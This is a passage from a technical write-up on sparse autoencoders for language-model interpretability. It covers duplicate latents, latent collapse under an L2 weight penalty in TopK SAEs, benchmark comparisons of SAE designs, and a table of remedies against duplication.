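Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty on the weights to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M. About 90% of the latents collapsed, and at k = 40 only 1,699 remained alive. One might have expected more sharing instead, because an L2 penalty works like weight decay. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty could shrink only the encoders, and in that case sharing should lower the penalty.

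Competition between latents probably explains this. The penalty shrinks every latent's encoder weights at every step, but only latents in the top k get a gradient from the reconstruction error that can offset this. A latent that rarely reaches the top k shrinks, scores lower and reaches it even less often. Half-strength copies are especially vulnerable. If the other latents competing for the last places score 3, a single French latent scoring 4 stays in the top k, but two copies scoring 2 each drop out. An L1 SAE has no such competition, so an L2 weight penalty should still favour sharing there.

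Alternating duplicates have no advantage in either design. Each duplicate needs a full-strength encoder, so a pair has at least twice the total squared length of a single latent. This explanation is incomplete, because BatchTopK latents also compete, yet Jedryszek and Crook's BatchTopK SAEs did not show the same sharp division between well-aligned latents and the rest.

About 35% of the surviving TopK latents appeared in other training runs, compared with under 2% without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook also averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of live latents, and at k = 40 this average barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.042. The average can't detect duplicates, because it would rise by only about 0.0006 even if every one of the 1,699 latents had one exact copy among the others. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the same average to look for the right L0, which suits it better because a wrong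 L0 can change the cosines of many pairs at once.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement in reproducibility comes from the smaller dictionary, but they leave the comparison with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents to future work.

### A comparison with known features

SynthSAEBench avoids some of these problems because its true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to compare L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, and adjusted the penalties during training so that the designs had the same L0. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well.

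The benchmark's scores could help distinguish the two kinds of duplicate. Both kinds lower uniqueness, but only alternating duplicates also lower F1. The main comparison reports F1 but not uniqueness, so it can't separate duplicates from other errors.

Matching pursuit prevents exact duplicates from being active together. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts what each one explains before selecting the next. Once it has selected a French latent, no signal remains along that direction, so an exact copy scores zero. However, preventing these duplicates doesn't ensure that the remaining latents are correct. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly.

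The benchmark's small dictionaries and nearly perpendicular true directions both limit what it can show about duplicates. The average nearest-neighbour cosine between true directions is about 0.15 in absolute value, so a penalty on similar directions would have an advantage that it might not have in a language model. A better test would use more latents than features and include some pairs of true features with a cosine near 0.9.

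### The remedies compared

The two middle columns of this table are derived from the formulas, and the last column gives the experimental results. "Untested" means the experiments described above didn't measure similarity or redundancy within the dictionary. None of the experiments counted co-active and alternating duplicates separately.

| Remedy | Co-active duplicates (derived) | Alternating duplicates (derived) | Measured |
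| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK and BatchTopK | Fewer if k is small | No effect | BatchTopK: lower nearest-neighbour cosine than L1 |
| Gated | No effect | No effect | Untested |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | Fewer, but the gradient may miss them | No effect | Untested |
| Matching pursuit | No exact copies | Near-copies still possible | Untested |
| Penalty on similar directions | Directions separate, but sharing may remain | Fewer | OrtSAE: lower nearest-neighbour cosine, less absorption |
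| Penalty on correlated activations | Fewer | Almost no effect | Untested |
| C²R | Directions separate, but sharing may remain | Fewer | Lower nearest-neighbour cosine, less absorption |
| Matryoshka | Fewer across boundaries | Fewer across boundaries | Lower nearest-neighbour cosine, less absorption |
| Mutual feature regularisation | No reduction, possibly more | No reduction from the penalty | Untested |
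| Denoising | No clear effect | Fewer | More diverse latents |
| L2 weight penalty | More with L1, fewer with TopK if places are scarce | Fewer | TopK: about 90% of latents collapsed, duplicates untested |
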